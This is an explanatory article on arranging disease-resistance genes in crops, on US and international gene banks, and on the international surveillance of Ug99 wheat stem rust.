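Oat researchers had proposed regional sets of genes half a century earlier. In 1969 J. A. Browning, one of the breeders of the Iowa multilines, and several colleagues suggested dividing crown rust resistance genes among regions along the route that the spores follow each year. The rust survives the winter in Texas and along the Gulf Coast, then spreads north to Iowa, Minnesota and Canada. If breeders in the south, middle and north used different genes, spores that had multiplied on southern oats would tend to lack the virulences needed to infect oats farther north.

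The plan required breeders in many states to forgo useful genes assigned to others, and nobody had the authority to enforce this. They never carried it out on a large enough scale to show whether it reduced rust. Buckthorn would also have made the plan less effective in the north, because the fungus reproduces on that shrub and so does not depend entirely on spores from the south.

British advisers tried to create farm-scale mosaics. From the 1970s, the UK Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey and the National Institute of Agricultural Botany, now Niab, sorted wheat and barley varieties into groups by their resistance to yellow rust or mildew. A farmer who had chosen a variety for one field could look up which groups were safe to grow next to it. The survey tested samples of the fungi each year, and advisers revised the groups as new races appeared.

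This advice was voluntary. It may have helped individual farms, but it did not prevent the rapid spread of varieties with *Yr17* in the 1990s. A farmer can also follow such a scheme and still grow varieties from the same two groups as everyone else in the county.

Rotating resistance genes suits blackleg of canola because the fungus survives on the stubble of the previous crop. Its spores come mainly from strains that could infect last year's variety, so a variety with different major genes has a better chance of stopping them. In Australia, the Grains Research and Development Corporation supports a program that labels varieties by resistance group. Researchers also sow plots of each group in the main canola regions and measure the disease. In 2012 they warned growers on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula, before most had sown, against a group whose resistance was failing there. Australian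 field experiments have also shown less blackleg where growers change resistance groups than where they repeat them.

Canada's canola industry introduced similar labels in the late 2010s, but seed companies choose whether to use them. Many Canadian varieties had relied on *Rlm3* until the fungus overcame it across much of the Prairies. Different brands can carry the same gene, so the labels are a better guide to rotating resistance than the variety names.

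China's problem resembles that of the oat breeders. Yellow rust cannot survive the hot summer on the eastern plains, but it persists on wheat in the cooler highlands of Gansu and neighboring provinces, and spreads from there in autumn. Chinese researchers have long proposed growing wheat with different resistance genes in the highlands and on the plains. Agricultural authorities and research institutes have partly carried out this plan in the highlands, alongside fungicide-treated seed and the replacement of some wheat with other crops. Official surveys record the area affected by rust and the races present, but they cannot show how much the distribution of genes contributed to controlling rust, because the other measures also reduce the number of spores that leave the highlands.

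### Experiments and models that compare the arrangements

Comparing arrangements fairly would take many years and many separate landscapes, so most of the evidence comes from models or from other fields. In 2013 the REX Consortium, a group of researchers who study resistance in medicine and agriculture, reviewed work on drugs and pesticides. According to *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*, the review found that combining two chemicals delayed resistance better than using them in turn or in different places. The advantage was most reliable when different genes controlled resistance to each chemical, because an organism resistant to one would then die from the other before it could reproduce.

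*Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* describes a three-year experiment with two genes for resistance to root-knot nematodes in peppers. Pyramiding, or combining both genes in one plant, worked best, followed by alternating the genes, mixing them and using one gene alone. Pyramided peppers also acted as traps, reducing soil infestation by up to 90 percent. Root-knot nematodes move little by themselves, so the result may not apply to rusts whose spores can cross a continent.

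Loup Rimbaud and colleagues ran 180,000 simulations of cereal rust for *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*. Each covered 48 seasons in a landscape of about 150 fields on 4 square kilometers. The epidemic began in fields of a susceptible variety, and the other fields had two major resistance genes in one of the four arrangements. At the lower mutation rate, one in 10 million, the pyramid never failed, while the other arrangements sometimes lost one or both genes. At the higher rate, one in 10,000, the other arrangements nearly always lost both genes within a season, but the pyramid lasted all 48 seasons in 30 percent of runs.

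The results were different for the emergence of a super-race. One emerged in almost every simulation with the higher mutation rate and no fitness penalty for virulence. When each virulence reduced infection of susceptible plants by 75 percent, a super-race became established in 49 percent of runs with pyramids and 41 percent with rotations, but only 11 percent with mosaics and 9 percent with mixtures.

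The infection rates in the table suggest why. In a mosaic, race 1,2 has to compete with a better-adapted specialist in every resistant field. In a rotation, the specialists lose most of their hosts whenever the gene changes, while race 1,2 can infect the resistant crop every year. In a pyramid, the specialists cannot infect the resistant crop.

Dispersal affects this competition as it does in barley mixtures, where a complex race gains most when spores scatter widely. Suppose a mosaic has equal areas of R1 and R2, and nine-tenths of the spores stay in the field that produced them. By the formula used for barley mixtures, race 1,2 is held back if its extra virulence reduces its fitness by more than 5 percent.

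Keeping out a super-race does not necessarily protect the farmer's crops, however. If race 1 spreads throughout the R1 fields and race 2 throughout the R2 fields, both crops are diseased and both genes have failed. The main advantage of having no super-race is that growers can still swap the varieties between fields or mix them, which would not help against race 1,2.

The simulations also favored pyramids because landscapes with a pyramid contained no variety with only one of the genes, and the fungus started without virulence for either. The nematode and grapevine studies suggest that the pyramids' advantage would shrink under ordinary commercial conditions, where seed companies have often already sold the genes separately. Rimbaud (2018) presented the results at a canola pathology workshop, but the simulated fungus reproduces only by cloning, while blackleg reproduces sexually every year.

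Zaffaroni and colleagues added sexual reproduction to the same model and set it up for grapevine downy mildew. When race 1 and race 2 mate, some of their offspring can inherit both virulences without a new mutation. This made a super-race more likely only where both single races were common, as in mosaics and mixtures. Mating can also separate the two virulences. Over a wide range of conditions, sexual reproduction did not change which arrangement worked best.

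Models of other diseases have ranked the arrangements differently. *Mosaics often outperform pyramids* reached the result in its title by simulating plant viruses in a landscape where wild or other hosts harbor the virus all year. The outcome depended mainly on the cost of virulence. When this cost is high, the virulent virus declines in the reservoir hosts and in fields without the matching gene. One earlier model, cited in *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*, found no difference in the pathogen's evolution between a two-gene pyramid and a random mixture of single-gene plants.

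Partial resistance can increase disease in a perennial crop. In simulations from *Quantitative Resistance Deployment Can Strengthen Epidemics in Perennial Plants* (2025), strains that had adapted to resistant plants did less harm to the plants they infected. Those plants lived longer and kept releasing spores, so some landscapes ended up with more disease than if every plant had been susceptible. This was most likely when plants with resistance that was 60 or 89 percent effective covered an intermediate share of the land. Nearly complete resistance still gave lasting protection. The increase in disease depends on infected plants surviving from year to year, so it is not a reason to avoid partial resistance in wheat, an annual crop.

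### Less disease now or longer-lasting genes

The best arrangement also depends on whether growers want short-term or long-term control. While both genes still worked in Rimbaud's simulations, all four arrangements protected the susceptible fields equally well, and only the share of land planted with resistant varieties mattered. A grower concerned with the next few harvests would therefore have little reason to prefer one arrangement over another. After both genes had failed, rotations gave the best control, probably because changing the variety repeatedly deprived the specialized races of hosts.

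Rotation can also restore a gene that has failed, but only if the races that overcome it reproduce less well than other races on plants without it. If race 1 reproduces 25 percent less well than race 0 on the remaining susceptible plants, its numbers relative to race 0 fall by 94 percent in ten cycles. If it reproduces equally well, its relative numbers do not fall, and it is still common when R1 returns. Even after a decline, race 1 starts to recover as soon as farmers plant R1 again. In the simulations, changing varieties every year preserved both genes more often than changing every three years, which gave a new race more time to establish itself.

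For a breeder, a fair comparison between pyramiding two genes and using them in sequence counts the total years of protection from both. If R1 and R2 would each last five years alone, using one after the other gives ten years. A pyramid that fails after eight years outlasts either gene alone but gives two years less protection than sequential use. *Combining Selective Pressures* points out that very few studies make this comparison, since most only test whether a pyramid outlasts a single gene. Sequential use also leaves the breeder with R2 in reserve when R1 fails, whereas the failure of a two-gene pyramid means finding a third gene.

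## Gene banks and US policy on genetic vulnerability

Breeders who run out of effective resistance genes often look for new ones in gene banks. After the corn blight of 1970, the United States put most of its public effort into these banks. It collected and stored more seed and asked specialists to report on each crop's weak points, but it left farmers free to choose what to plant.

### The 1972 report

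After the epidemic, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined whether other crops could fail in the same way. Its findings appeared as the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), the council being the body that carries out the academy's studies. The committee found that a few varieties dominated most American crops in 1969:

| Crop | Leading varieties | Share of the crop's area |
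|---|---|---|
| Peas | 2 | 96 percent |
| Snap beans | 3 | 76 percent |
| Potatoes | 4 | 72 percent |
| Corn | 6 inbred lines | 71 percent |
| Sweet potatoes | 1 | 69 percent |
| Rice | 4 | 65 percent |
| Soybeans | 6 | 56 percent |
| Cotton | 3 | 53 percent |
| Wheat | 9 | 50 percent |

The corn figure is the share of land under hybrids that had at least one of six publicly bred inbreds as a parent. Even this figure understates the danger in 1970, because most hybrids then shared Texas cytoplasm. The wheat figure may overstate the danger, since the nine leading varieties could have had different combinations of rust resistance genes.

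The committee concluded that American crops were genetically vulnerable. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, by the corn breeder Donald Duvick, summarizes the committee's recommendations. The number of widely grown varieties of each crop should increase, and breeders should make both their new varieties and their breeding stock more diverse. The government should do more to collect, store and describe the world's disappearing crop diversity.

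Congress could pay for collecting and storing seed. To increase the number of widely grown varieties, it would have had to subsidize the less popular ones or restrict the most popular ones, and it did neither. Chai and colleagues found that American wheat did become more diverse over the following decades, but no law required this or would prevent a reversal.

### What the government funded

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had collected foreign seed since the 1890s and opened a national seed storage laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, in 1958. In the 1970s it organized its scattered collections into the National Plant Germplasm System. (Germplasm is seed, cuttings or other living material from which breeders can grow plants.) The 1990 farm law gave this work a firmer legal basis. It also specifies that USDA should supply samples free of charge, according to *CGC Chairs Meeting*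 (2026), a set of slides by the system's leader, Neha Kothari, and several colleagues.

The system now has 22 gene bank units and sends out about 200,000 samples a year for research. It holds 600,000 accessions from more than 16,000 species, according to *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative* (Daily, 2026).

Funding did not keep up with this growth. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that the system received $23.3 million in fiscal 1996, including $19.5 million from USDA's Agricultural Research Service. The service's contribution had fallen by 14 percent after inflation since 1992, while the collections had grown by 10 percent, so its funding per accession had fallen by about 22 percent. Each new accession adds a permanent cost because someone has to keep testing and regrowing it.

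The pattern was similar abroad. *Crop Diversity at Risk* (2002), a study from Imperial College London, found that collections had grown since 1996 in 66 percent of the countries surveyed, while gene bank budgets had shrunk in 25 percent and stayed the same in another 35 percent.

### Crop Germplasm Committees and the 1993 review

USDA relies on Crop Germplasm Committees for advice on individual crops. It counts 44 committees, which cover nearly all the country's economically important crops. Their members are volunteers from government, universities and companies.

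USDA's *Crop Germplasm Committees* lists writing crop vulnerability statements among the committees' duties. Each statement assesses the threats to a crop and whether the stored germplasm is adequate to meet them. USDA's *Orientation to Crop Vulnerability Statements* asks each committee to review its statement when it meets, usually once a year. The curator of the collection gives an update, the committee revises the text, and USDA posts it online. The committees also keep reports on the status of their crops for Congress and officials, according to USDA's *About the Crop Germplasm Committees*.

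This advice has been slow to become routine. USDA slides from 2016, more than 40 years after the academy's report, still listed the statements as a key priority and offered a template for writing them. At their March 2026 meeting, committee chairs got another reminder to update them regularly. A committee can warn that a crop depends on one resistance gene, but it cannot stop a company from selling another variety with that gene or a farmer from planting it.

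The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reviewed genetic vulnerability again and defined it more carefully. A crop is vulnerable if its genetic makeup leaves it uniformly susceptible to a pest, disease or environmental hazard, creating the potential for disaster. Uniformity in height or ripening date does not meet this definition, but a genetically varied population can still be vulnerable if all its members share one weakness. The American chestnut was genetically diverse, yet a fungus from abroad nearly wiped it out. The report describes such cases as unusual and reliance on a single source of resistance as the more common danger.

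Measuring vulnerability in this sense requires data on pests and pathogens, planted areas and shared genes, all of which the reviewers found hard to get. Public research networks tracked pathogens for a few major crops but did little for minor ones. USDA had stopped collecting data on planted areas, so two decades after the blight the government had less information about what farmers were planting, even though it was storing far more seed.

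The National Research Council also observed that farmers generally do not worry about vulnerability until it affects production, and then depend on breeders for a replacement variety. Rich countries often have one ready. Many poorer countries have weak breeding or seed programs, so a resistant accession in a gene bank may be of little use to their farmers for years.

### How a gene bank keeps seed alive

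Collectors gather seed from many plants at a site to capture some of the variation among them, and record the place, the date and any local name. In fiscal 2025, the US system ran modest expeditions to find wild beans in New Mexico, magnolias in Puerto Rico and the Southeast, and honeysuckles in Minnesota.

At Fort Collins, staff register each seed sample and dry it at 5°C and 24 percent relative humidity. They check the species, test how many seeds germinate, count the seeds and seal them in foil packets or small tubes. They store the packets in freezers at −18°C and the tubes in the vapor above liquid nitrogen.

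Drying seeds matters as much as cooling them. By a common rule of thumb, a seed's storage life doubles each time its temperature falls by 5°C or its moisture content falls by one percentage point. Cooling grain from 25°C to 5°C would extend its life 16-fold, and drying it from 12 to 7 percent moisture would extend it another 32-fold, for a total of about 500-fold. The rule applies only above freezing. Dry seeds of wheat, rice and barley can still stay alive in a freezer for many decades, but damp seeds die when ice forms in their cells.

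Even frozen seed slowly dies, so the laboratory retests its seed every 10 to 20 years. International standards call for regrowing an accession when germination falls below 85 percent of its initial level, or when too few seeds remain. Staff sow some of the seed in a field or greenhouse, keep stray pollen away, harvest the new seed and put it through the same process. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, but a corn accession may need hundreds of hand pollinations.

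Regrowing can also lose the genes the bank is meant to preserve. Suppose 5 percent of the plants in a wheat landrace carry a useful resistance gene. If staff regrow the landrace from 20 random plants, the chance that none of them carries the gene is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 percent. With 100 plants, it is 0.6 percent. A gene bank short of land or labor may therefore keep an accession alive while losing much of its diversity.

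Cocoa and mango seeds die when dried, and apple and potato varieties do not breed true from seed, so gene banks keep crops like these as living plants, tissue cultures, or buds and shoot tips frozen in liquid nitrogen. Fort Collins had 5,684 accessions from such plants in February 2026, compared with 430,739 seed accessions from the national system.

### Backlogs and missing data

Kothari lists worsening delays in regrowing seed among the system's main constraints, along with shortages of curators and technicians. The delays vary by site and crop and increase the risk that seed will die before anyone replaces it.

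Figures for the Fort Collins laboratory suggest that keeping up with testing is hard. Testing 430,739 accessions every 10 to 20 years would require about 22,000 to 43,000 tests a year. The laboratory recently tested 12,930 samples, including newly arrived ones. If that was a full year's work, one round of testing would take at least 33 years, although the other gene banks in the system can also test seed. Fort Collins seems to hold copies of nearly three-quarters of the system's accessions, so a fire or flood at another site could destroy some that have no backup at Fort Collins.

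Part of the difficulty may come from how the system measures success. Kothari notes that the usual measures are the number of accessions and the number of samples sent out. A curator can raise both while the stored seed deteriorates. She proposes also tracking losses, progress in regrowing seed and how well backups are coordinated.

National gene banks elsewhere have similar weaknesses. *From preserving options to exercising options* (Guarino 2026) describes a review of 20 of them that found widespread problems with funding, management, information and safety duplication (storing copies at another site). A second analysis found that the collections had large gaps and many duplicates because much of the collecting had been opportunistic. Duplicates in other banks protect against loss, but breeders waste tests when they screen the same landrace under different names.

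A breeder also needs information about the stored samples. In the most quoted estimate, from 1984, J. P. Peeters and J. T. Williams put the number of samples worldwide at some 2 million, of which 65 percent lacked even basic data on their origin, 80 percent lacked data on useful traits and 95 percent lacked any evaluation, such as a test of disease resistance. Databases have improved greatly since then, but a disease test still takes space, labor and a supply of the pathogen, and a sample that resisted the pathogen races of 1990 may not resist those of today.

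FAO counted about 5.9 million accessions in more than 850 gene banks for its *Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2025). That total is a poor measure of diversity. In its previous report, from 2010, FAO estimated that less than a third of the world's accessions were distinct.

### From a wild rice in Uttar Pradesh to IR36

The standard example of a gene bank's value is resistance to rice grassy stunt virus. Infected plants become short and bushy and produce almost no grain. The virus is carried by the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect. Outbreaks spread in South and Southeast Asia around 1970, as farmers adopted the new high-yielding rice varieties.

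Scientists at IRRI, in the Philippines, exposed more than 6,700 samples of cultivated and wild rice to the virus. Only one, a sample of the wild species *Oryza nivara* from the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, had useful resistance. The resistance depended on a single dominant gene, so breeders could transfer it to modern varieties by backcrossing.

| Step | Approximate date | Time since the step before |
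|---|---|---|
| Collectors take the *O. nivara* sample | early 1960s | |
| IRRI finds its resistance | 1970 | about 7 years |
| IRRI releases the first resistant varieties | 1974 | 4 years |
| The resistant variety IR36 reaches farmers | 1976 | 2 years |
| IR36 covers more than 10 million hectares | early 1980s | about 5 years |

Breeders released a variety only about four years after finding the gene, partly because rice in the tropics can go through two or three generations a year. They could start at once because somebody had collected the wild rice before it had any known use. An expedition launched after the outbreaks would have taken longer and might have missed the right population.

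The case also supports keeping large collections. If one accession in 6,700 carries a gene and a breeder screens 1,000 at random, the chance of finding it is about 14 percent. Useful genes are usually more common than this, and a well-planned search would start with accessions from places where the disease is common. Still, nobody could have predicted that this wild rice would carry the gene.

The gene for resistance to grassy stunt virus did not make Asian rice more diverse. IR36, which carried the gene, also resisted several other diseases and pests and ripened early, and it became probably the most widely planted rice variety up to that time. In the early 1980s, a new strain of the virus that could infect the resistant varieties appeared in the Philippines.

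### Searching the Watkins wheats by DNA

In the 1920s and 1930s Arthur Watkins, a botanist at Cambridge, England, assembled landrace wheats from 32 countries, many of them bought in local markets. The John Innes Centre, a research institute in Norwich, now keeps the 827 that survive. Lewis and Saunders used this collection to look for resistance to the yellow rust that had overcome *Yr15*.

A Chinese and British team led by Shifeng Cheng and Simon Griffiths sequenced all 827 landraces and about 200 modern wheats for *Harnessing landrace diversity empowers wheat breeding* (*Nature*, 2024). The landraces fell into seven ancestral groups, but modern wheats descend mainly from two of them. The modern varieties lacked at least 60 percent of the genetic variation found in the landraces.

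The sequences make a search faster. Researchers who infect the landraces with a pathogen can compare the DNA of resistant and susceptible plants to find stretches that only the resistant ones share. They can then look for those stretches in any other sequenced wheat without growing it, and breeders can use them as markers when they backcross. IRRI's scientists had to test every sample because they couldn't use the result from one to predict the next.

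This kind of comparison works poorly for very rare genes. If only one of the 827 landraces resists a disease, thousands of stretches of DNA may be unique to it, and the comparison can't show which one confers resistance. The *O. nivara* gene would have posed this problem. To get around it, the team crossed dozens of the landraces with a modern spring wheat called Paragon. About half the inbred lines from such a cross inherit any given gene from the landrace, so a gene that is rare in the collection becomes common enough to locate. Making these populations takes several years, and researchers still have to grow and infect them. Sequencing shortens the search, but breeders can only find genes in seed that gene banks have kept alive, in this case for about 90 years.

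### Svalbard and the seed collection near Aleppo

A gene bank can lose its collection in a single disaster. A typhoon flooded the Philippine national gene bank in 2006, and a fire damaged it in 2012. The usual protection is to store copies of the collection elsewhere, preferably in another country.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. Refrigeration keeps the seed at −18°C, and the surrounding permafrost would keep it below freezing for some time if the power failed. The vault now holds more than 1.3 million samples. Each gene bank owns the sealed boxes it deposits and only that bank can withdraw them, so breeders cannot order seed from the vault.

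The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its gene bank at Tel Hadya, near Aleppo in Syria. The bank specialized in wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and other dryland crops, many of them first domesticated nearby. Between 2008 and 2014 ICARDA sent copies of about four-fifths of the collection to Svalbard. Civil war drove out most of the staff from 2012, but a few people kept the cold rooms running for several more years. By 2015 ICARDA could no longer regrow seed there or send it to breeders.

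ICARDA then made the first withdrawal from the vault, taking out about 38,000 samples in 2015. Two more withdrawals, in 2017 and 2019, brought the total to about 116,000. Staff sowed the seed at new sites in Lebanon and Morocco and began returning fresh copies to Svalbard in 2017. The backup worked, but restoring the collection took years because each packet held only a few hundred seeds and staff could regrow only part of the collection each season. ICARDA could recover seed it had not copied to Svalbard only if another gene bank had it.

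The United States had 156,950 samples from 2,183 species in the vault as of early 2026, equal to about a quarter of the national system's accessions. Most of the other accessions depend on backups inside the country, mainly at Fort Collins. Kothari reports that the most recent US deposit in the vault was in September 2023.

### The plant treaty

*O. nivara* was sent from India to the Philippines when scientists exchanged seed informally. Since 1993 the Convention on Biological Diversity has recognized each country's right to control access to its genetic resources. Many developing countries wanted this right because foreign companies were profiting from their plants. But crop breeders could not realistically negotiate a separate agreement for every sample, since a modern wheat variety may have ancestors from dozens of countries.

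The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004, replaces these negotiations with one standard contract for 64 crops and forages. It covers public-domain samples controlled by member governments and the collections of international centers such as IRRI and ICARDA. A recipient may use the seed for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but may not claim intellectual property rights that limit others' access to the sample in the form received. A company that develops a new variety from the seed and prevents others from breeding with it must pay 0.77 percent of the variety's sales into a common fund. If others may breed with it freely, payment is voluntary.

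The list includes wheat, rice, corn and potatoes but not other important crops such as soybeans, peanuts and tomatoes, so the contract does not automatically apply to them. Users have paid little into the fund, which developing countries have long complained about. Companies can increasingly work from published DNA sequences without ordering the seed, and the treaty's members have argued for years about whether companies should pay for that too.

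The United States ratified the treaty in December 2016 and became a party in March 2017. Its gene banks have used the standard contract for all international requests since January 2024. In 2025 they sent about 14,000 samples to recipients in 45 countries.

### US gene banks since 2025

On February 13, 2025, the government dismissed about 30 employees of the National Plant Germplasm System, or 10 percent of its staff, according to an informal survey by retired USDA scientists reported in Science's *U.S. gene banks, key to new crops, hobbled by Trump job cuts* (2025). About ten others accepted an offer to resign, bringing the loss to about 13 percent of the staff, and the government froze or cancelled about ten vacancies.

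Those dismissed included Kothari, whom USDA had hired four months earlier to streamline and improve the collections. The department soon reinstated her, and Daily reports that several of her staff also returned. In *USDA NPGS Letter 3.18.2025* (2025), trade associations, farmers' organizations and academic societies told the agriculture secretary that they strongly supported the National Plant Germplasm System.

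USDA next decided to close its largest research center, in Beltsville, Maryland. Guarino (2026), in *The NPGS after Beltsville*, cites the department's estimate that repairs and modernization would cost $500 million at once and $40 million a year afterward. The main seed collections are elsewhere, so the closure would not directly endanger them. But Beltsville houses the National Germplasm Resources Laboratory, whose staff organize collecting trips, handle international exchange and coordinate the crop committees. Guarino worries that USDA will divide them among several sites and lose their knowledge of how the parts of the system fit together.

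Under USDA's *REE Organizational Restructuring* (2026), some of the construction money once meant for Beltsville would pay for the design of a central germplasm distribution center in Ames, Iowa. The center could make orders simpler to fill, but it would not by itself clear the backlog of samples waiting to be regrown.

In October 2026 a judge found USDA's reorganization plans likely illegal and halted them until at least December 11, when the current federal budget runs out (SEJ, 2026, *USDA Scientists Get Reprieve From Lab Closures, But For How Long?*). Congress had barred USDA from reorganizing without the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees, a provision the judge called significant (Heckman, 2026, *Judge extends temporary pause in USDA relocations as he considers indefinite freeze*). The Beltsville Agricultural Research Center therefore stays open for now (Hogan,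 2026, *Judge halts Trump’s proposed closure of Beltsville Agricultural Research Center*). USDA was still carrying out the steps that the order did not expressly forbid (Heckman, 2026, *USDA, undeterred by judge’s stay, moves ‘full-bore ahead’ with reorganization steps*).

That same month USDA announced $180 million over two years to sequence the national collection. The money comes from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government corporation that finances farm programs. The department's 2027 budget is 19 percent below the 2026 level. Cramer (2026) reports in *USDA leaders announce efforts to investigate seed prices and unlock genetic information* that the department will start with its collections of major crops and give US companies access to the data.

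The money comes to $300 for each of the 600,000 accessions. The sequences could make searches like the one in the Watkins wheats possible for many more crops, if researchers also measure how the plants respond to disease. Breeders could still use the sequence of a dead accession to learn what they had lost, but they could not cross the accession with other plants. The sequencing program lasts two years, but the curators and technicians who keep the seed alive need funding every year.

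## Ug99 and the international surveillance of wheat rust

Turning a gene-bank sample into a variety takes years, so breeders need early notice of new pathogen races. Wheat scientists built an international warning system after colleagues found a new race of stem rust in Uganda in 1998. *Evaluation of elite wheat (Triticum aestivum L.) genotypes for resistance* notes that stem rust can ruin a crop that looked healthy three weeks before harvest.

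### The race that overcame Sr31

By 1998, resistant varieties had kept stem rust rare in most countries for about three decades. Many of these varieties relied on the gene *Sr31*, which breeders had moved into wheat on a piece of rye chromosome. The same piece carried resistance to other diseases and often raised yield, so *Sr31* spread widely even where breeders were not thinking about stem rust. Some breeders had stopped testing for the disease.

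The Ugandan race was the first known to overcome *Sr31*. Researchers described it in 1999, and it became known as Ug99. It could also overcome many older resistance genes, and *Sr31* had been the last effective gene in many wheats. More than 80 percent of available varieties were susceptible, according to Seed World's *The Battle Against Ug99 Wheat Stem Rust* (2022).

Ug99 probably did not arise by mutation from a long-established race. Li, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of the Ug99 lineage of the wheat stem rust pathogen*, compared its genome with that of an Australian sample from the race 21 group, which has been common in southern Africa since the 1920s. A stem rust cell has two nuclei, each with its own set of 18 chromosomes. One nucleus was nearly the same in both strains, with about 9,000 single-letter DNA differences, compared with at least 876,000 between any other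 pair of nuclei.

Sexual reproduction would have mixed the DNA of race 21's two nuclei before passing it on, but Li and colleagues found no sign of such mixing. They concluded that two strains, one of them unknown, had fused and exchanged whole nuclei. A rust can therefore acquire half of another strain's genes in one step rather than through separate mutations. Yellow rust seems to do the same. *Long‐term surveillance reveals hybridization by nuclear reassortment and intercontinental spread* describes a strain found in Arkansas in 2013 that probably combines nuclei from two strains already present in the United States.

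### Later variants

Ug99 has also kept mutating. Pathologists name a stem rust race by testing it on 20 wheat lines with different resistance genes, arranged in five sets of four. Each letter of the name shows which lines in one set the race can infect, and T means all four. The table shows four of the genes.

| Race | Found in | *Sr24* | *Sr31* | *Sr36* | *SrTmp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTKSK (original Ug99) | Uganda, 1998 | effective | overcome | effective | effective |
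| TTKST (Ug99 variant) | Kenya, 2006 | overcome | overcome | effective | effective |
| TTTSK (Ug99 variant) | Kenya, 2007 | effective | overcome | overcome | effective |
| TTKTT (Ug99 variant) | Kenya, 2014 | overcome | overcome | effective | overcome |
| TKTTF (a different lineage) | Iran, 2010; Ethiopia, 2012 | effective | effective | overcome | overcome |

The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico maps where surveyors have found each race. CIMMYT's *Status Summary* (2021) counted 15 variants of Ug99 in 14 countries, from South Africa to Egypt and east to Iran and Iraq. The number of variants had risen to 17 by 2022.

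### Borlaug's warning and the breeding program

Norman Borlaug, whose short-strawed wheats had helped start the Green Revolution, inspected infected wheat in Kenya in 2005. He and a panel of experts warned that Ug99 was likely to spread far beyond East Africa and that most of the world's wheat had no defense against it. The effort that followed was launched as the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative (BGRI) in 2008 and has been based at Cornell University.

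Breeders sent wheat lines to nurseries at Njoro in Kenya and several sites in Ethiopia. Staff there plant short rows of each line near highly susceptible wheat, let rust spread from it, and score the lines through the season. Ug99 was already present in both countries, so breeders elsewhere could test their lines without importing the fungus. CIMMYT's breeders tried to combine several partial-resistance genes instead of relying on one new major gene, while other researchers worked on gene stacks. The nurseries are still in use. Researchers in Njoro and in Debre Zeit, Ethiopia, contributed to a study of North American wheat by Gill, Conley and colleagues (2026), *Stem rust resistance in North American spring wheat to Ug99*.

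BGRI partners have bred hundreds of resistant varieties that farmers now grow on a large scale in priority regions, according to Aarhus University's *Successful surveillance results in early first detection of Ug99 in South Asia*. CIAT's *A crop disease without borders*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 27 active breeding programs for stem rust resistance that serve 35 countries and protect about a third of the world's wheat area. The brief argues for more funding, and its area figure does not show how much of that wheat resists each current race.

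### The Digalu epidemic

Ethiopia's stem rust epidemic of 2013–14 tested a program built around Ug99, because a different race, TKTTF, caused it. Many farmers grew Digalu, a wheat whose resistance gene *SrTmp* stopped the original Ug99 but not TKTTF. *Distribution, dynamics, and physiological races of wheat stem rust* reports that TKTTF first appeared in Ethiopia in 2012, on Digalu, two years after it was detected in Iran.

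Digalu lost up to 92 percent of its yield in the worst-affected areas. *Wheat rust epidemics damage Ethiopian wheat production* puts average losses at about 50 percent. *Associations between women's bargaining power and the adoption of rust-resistant wheat varieties* gives this figure as a share of the national crop. That is probably a misreading, since *Characterization of molecular diversity and genome-wide mapping of loci associated with resistance* describes the epidemic as severe but localized.

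The Digalu race could not overcome *Sr31*, the gene whose failure had caused the alarm. A wheat with both *Sr31* and *SrTmp* would have resisted both the original Ug99 and the Digalu race. But that combination would not have been safe for long in East Africa, because Ug99 variants able to overcome both genes turned up in Kenya in 2014.

Breeders responded by testing their wheats against more races. *Characterization of Ethiopian Wheat Germplasm for Resistance to Four Puccinia graminis* describes a trial of 97 bread wheats and 14 durum wheats in separate nurseries, each infected with a single race. Some lines that resisted Ug99 as adult plants were relatively susceptible to the Digalu race, a weakness that testing only against Ug99 would not have revealed. The most effective resistance to all four races came from *Sr24*, which other Ug99 variants had already overcome in Kenya.

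Breeding against Ug99 was still reasonable, since Ug99 was present in Ethiopia and Digalu resisted it. The danger was treating resistance to Ug99 as resistance to stem rust in general. Surveyors had found the Digalu race a year before the main epidemic, but one season is rarely enough time to replace the seed of a popular variety.

### From an infected field to a farmer's decision

Ethiopia began piloting an early warning system in 2015 and put it into full use in 2017. *Early warning and advisory can contribute to enhanced wheat stem and yellow rust management* (Euler, Blasch and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The laboratory times in the table come mainly from the Global Rust Reference Center in Denmark.

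| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Rust becomes visible after infection | about two weeks |
| Surveyors inspect fields and upload records | near real time once they visit |
| Samples travel to a laboratory | days to weeks |
| Staff revive the fungus and multiply it on seedlings | usually a few weeks |
| Staff test its race on 20 wheat lines | 17 days per test, often repeated two or three times |
| Alternatively, a portable DNA test identifies the strain | within 48 hours of sampling |
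| Computer models forecast infection risk | daily, for the next seven days |
| Experts issue advice | weekly |

The field survey can miss a new outbreak. If one wheat field in 200 is infected and surveyors inspect 100 fields at random, they have a 39 percent chance of visiting at least one infected field. With 500 fields, the chance rises to 92 percent. Surveyors can improve their chances by visiting places where rust usually appears first, but fewer visits still mean later detection.

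To identify the race, the laboratory needs living spores. *Wheat Stem Rust Back in Europe* (Patpour, Hovmøller and colleagues, 2022) reports that 91 of 479 samples from Europe and Siberia arrived dead or could not be revived. Staff place the living samples on damp paper, rub them onto susceptible seedlings and collect the new spores. They then infect young plants of the 20 test lines and score the reaction on a scale from 0 (no visible infection) to 4 (large pustules). A mixed sample takes longer because staff have to separate the races and test each one.

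DNA tests are much faster and can often use dead samples. The MARPLE method uses a handheld sequencer to read parts of the fungus's genome that distinguish known strains, according to the John Innes Centre's *MARPLE diagnostics*. However, strains in one genetic group can differ in virulence. The original Ug99 and its variants belong to the same group, so a farmer would still need to know which variant was present before relying on *Sr24*. Tests that read the avirulence genes could detect these differences. *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains* links changes in these genes to recent epidemics.

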